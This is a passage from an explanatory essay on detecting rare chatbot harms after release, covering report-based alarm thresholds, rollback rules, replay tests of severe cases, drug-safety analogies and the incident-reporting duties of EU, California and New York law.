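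A company that knows how many conversations each version handled can do better by dividing reports by conversations. Fixing an unrelated annoyance then can't create a false signal, but publicity still can. If a newspaper story raises the share of cases that people report from 1% to 2%, a model no more harmful than the last one will get two reports a week instead of one. After ten weeks, it will have the same 84% chance of setting off the alarm as a model that had doubled the harm. Dai and colleagues treat how readily users report real harms separately from how readily they report harms that did not happen, and a news story can raise both. The scanner is the better guide in such a week because it doesn't depend on what users have read.

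### Alarms, rollbacks and single severe cases

An alarm should lead to an action that the company chose in advance. After the fact there will always be reasons to wait, such as good satisfaction scores. For the running example, the rules might look like this:

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Someone reports a death or another severe case | A reviewer reads the conversation within a day, and engineers replay it on both models |
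| The number of cases reaches the alarm threshold | Engineers stop other changes to the product, and reviewers check the cases within a day |
| The reviewers uphold the alarm | All users return to the old model unless a named executive gives written reasons against it |
| The holdback group shows the same rise | Analysts look for a cause outside the candidate, such as news coverage or a faulty scanner |

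How strict the alarm threshold should be depends on how likely an alarm is to be real and what happens if the company acts on a false one. If the company gave the candidate a 10% chance of having doubled the harm and a 90% chance of having left it unchanged, about two in three alarms at the 16-case threshold would be real. The third would send users back to an old model that was just as safe, and they would lose some improvements for a few days. A doubling that continues causes 14 extra cases a day. For a serious harm, this favors going back first and investigating afterward. The case for going back is weaker if the old model has serious faults of its own, as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI returned to did.

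Abraham and colleagues would leave more of the decision to experts. They attach responses such as audits or mandatory reporting to each of six risk phases, but want people who know the technology to assign the phase. A company with full logs has much better counts than a public database, so it can safely use a number to trigger the review. Abraham and colleagues also suggest fixed rules for vulnerable groups and critical infrastructure that apply regardless of any statistical estimate.

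Severe cases need such a rule because one death will never cross a statistical threshold. Doctors sometimes stop a suspected drug (*dechallenge*) or give it again (*rechallenge*) to see how the reaction changes. Balendran and colleagues liken these to tests that try to reproduce an AI error and to *ablation studies*, in which engineers remove one part of the system at a time to find which one caused it.

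Suppose engineers replay the conversation 1,000 times on each model, and the old model gives the harmful reply twice and the candidate 40 times, making the candidate about 20 times as likely to give it in that conversation. If the candidate's count falls to two when engineers restore the old system prompt, the new prompt is probably the cause. The replays don't show how common such conversations are, or whether the reply contributed to the death. A rollback also tests the cause across the whole population. If the release caused the increase, the daily count should fall from about 29 cases to 14, and a count that stays high would point to another cause.

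Dai and colleagues propose that a rollback of ChatGPT should also trigger a post-mortem on the internal evaluations that the model passed. The post-mortem is easier if the company has published its forecasts. Before promotion, the company could state the rate it expects for each harm, from Deployment Simulation or any other method, along with the limit and alarm threshold for that harm. Three months later, it could publish what happened, including for harms that never set off an alarm. Drug companies already have to submit safety reports at set points after approval. Over ten releases, readers would learn how far to trust the company's forecasts, which they can't learn from one successful forecast.

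### Whether a release that can be undone needs certifying

A company that can withdraw a model in a day could release it and monitor for harm instead of certifying it first. In the running example, about ten extra cases occur before surveillance detects the doubling, and up to 28 more occur during a day of review and a day of rollback. A trial on 1% of users would have led to 10 to 13 extra cases over 10 to 13 weeks. Release with surveillance therefore causes somewhat more harm than the trial, but it takes only three days. If the candidate is harmless or safer, which the company thought likely, users get it months earlier.

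METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a version of this argument based on experience with a slow study. The study randomly assigned 153 people without laboratory training to use either a language model or only the internet while they attempted basic virology-related lab work for eight weeks. The model did not significantly increase their success on the core tasks taken together, which surprised many experts. Four new frontier models came out during the study. METR concludes that companies can't run such a trial for every release. It recommends perhaps two a year, with faster tests in between and tighter safeguards if a trial finds a problem.

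The post limits this approach to releases that a company can largely reverse. The approach doesn't work if nobody can roll back the release, if the stakes between trials are intolerably high, or if the next trial is too far off. Each of these conditions excludes many cases of rare harm from chatbots.

*Open weights.* A developer that lets people download a model loses the scanner, the holdback group and the rollback. Certification before release therefore matters more for these models, but it takes just as many samples to rule out rare harms. Developers can run the model on their own servers for some months first and publish the weights only if surveillance finds nothing.

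*Irreversible harms.* A rollback prevents new cases but does not undo harm already done. The ten extra cases before the alarm are tolerable if the harm is a rude reply, but much less tolerable if it is a death. Rollback also gives little protection against a very large increase. A candidate that made the harm 100 times as common would cause about 2,800 extra cases in two days at full scale, but only about 28 in a canary release to 1% of users. The canary release would reveal an increase that large within hours, so surveillance after promotion does not replace it.

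Slow detection limits how much harm a rollback can prevent. Suppose the harm takes six weeks of daily conversation to develop, and the candidate sets 100 extra people a week on that path. By the time the first of them shows any sign, 600 are on it. They may recover when the old model returns, or they may already hold the beliefs that lead to the harm. The benefit of a rollback also depends on the scanner. At one report per hundred cases, the rollback would come after 1,000 extra people had been harmed.

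Reversibility therefore supports promotion without certification only when the model runs on the company's own servers and has had a canary release, and only for harms that a scanner can find quickly. A company that relies on this argument should publish its detection time, because otherwise nobody can check whether the release was reversible in practice.

### Proposals that borrow from drug safety

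Balendran and colleagues were among the earlier writers to describe in detail what AI developers could learn from *pharmacovigilance*, the monitoring of drugs after approval. They call the AI equivalent *algorithmovigilance*, a name from a 2021 proposal by Embi. Besides detailed case reports and tests of causation, they recommend a shared vocabulary, so that different hospitals describe the same failure in the same terms, and a leaflet for each system that lists its known harms by frequency. On drug leaflets, "very rare" means fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients. The harm in the running example is about a hundred times rarer than that, so a chatbot's leaflet would need additional categories for rarer harms.

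Their proposal is for medical AI, where a doctor or nurse is often present to notice errors and regulators mostly approve systems that don't change after approval. Chatbots usually have neither advantage. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (2026) considers health chatbots that people use on their own. It recommends standard adverse-event reports, targeted surveillance for harms visible only across a population, and periodic audits to check whether safety has worsened since release. It acknowledges that these methods need adapting to a product that changes continuously and answers differently each time. Its example is an imaginary mental-health chatbot with more than a million monthly users aged 13 to 25, which it would place in the strictest class.

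Williams and Scurrell call drug surveillance the closest analogue for monitoring harms that build up over months, such as emotional dependence. They want outside bodies to do the monitoring because, they argue, companies have commercial reasons to look for evidence that a product is ready. The same concern applies to alarm rules, since a company that writes its own rules can set the threshold high. But outside bodies would need access to the company's logs, because otherwise they would have to rely on news reports.

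In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the governor's request, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend a government system that requires developers to report certain harms and allows users to report them too. They would start with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because irrelevant submissions have overwhelmed other reporting systems, and extend it as reports come in. They expect underreporting even where reports are mandatory, as has happened in vaccine reporting. Safe harbors can help with this. For example, American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which runs the system on behalf of the aviation regulator.

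One of their suggestions seems mistaken for rare harms. Under it, a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it did enough verifiable testing before release and published a summary. This would reward testing, but no feasible test before release can find a harm that affects one user in a million each week. The exemption would therefore remove reports on the harms for which they are most needed.

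### What the law requires companies to report

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest reporting duty, though much of it has yet to take practical effect. *Article 73*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, to national authorities from August 2, 2026. The text adopted in 2024 gives providers up to 15 days to report after learning of an incident, ten days if someone has died, and two days for the most widespread incidents or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presents the duty as a way to detect risks early.

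The rules for high-risk systems now start later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8, amended the Act and entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Until those dates, the reporting duty for high-risk systems probably has little practical effect.

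A general chatbot isn't automatically a high-risk system. The more relevant duty is in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law is aimed at catastrophes, such as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and at events such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective January 1, 2027, gives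 developers 72 hours to report similar incidents.

Williams and Scurrell argue that the high thresholds in the European and Californian laws contribute to a severe undercount of harm. The laws also apply to each incident separately. In the running example, the doubling adds 100 cases a week among 100 million people, and every one of them may look like the cases the old model caused. If the harm is a reinforced delusion that doesn't lead to serious injury, the company could find the doubling in its own logs within a day and have no duty under any of these incident-reporting rules to tell anyone.
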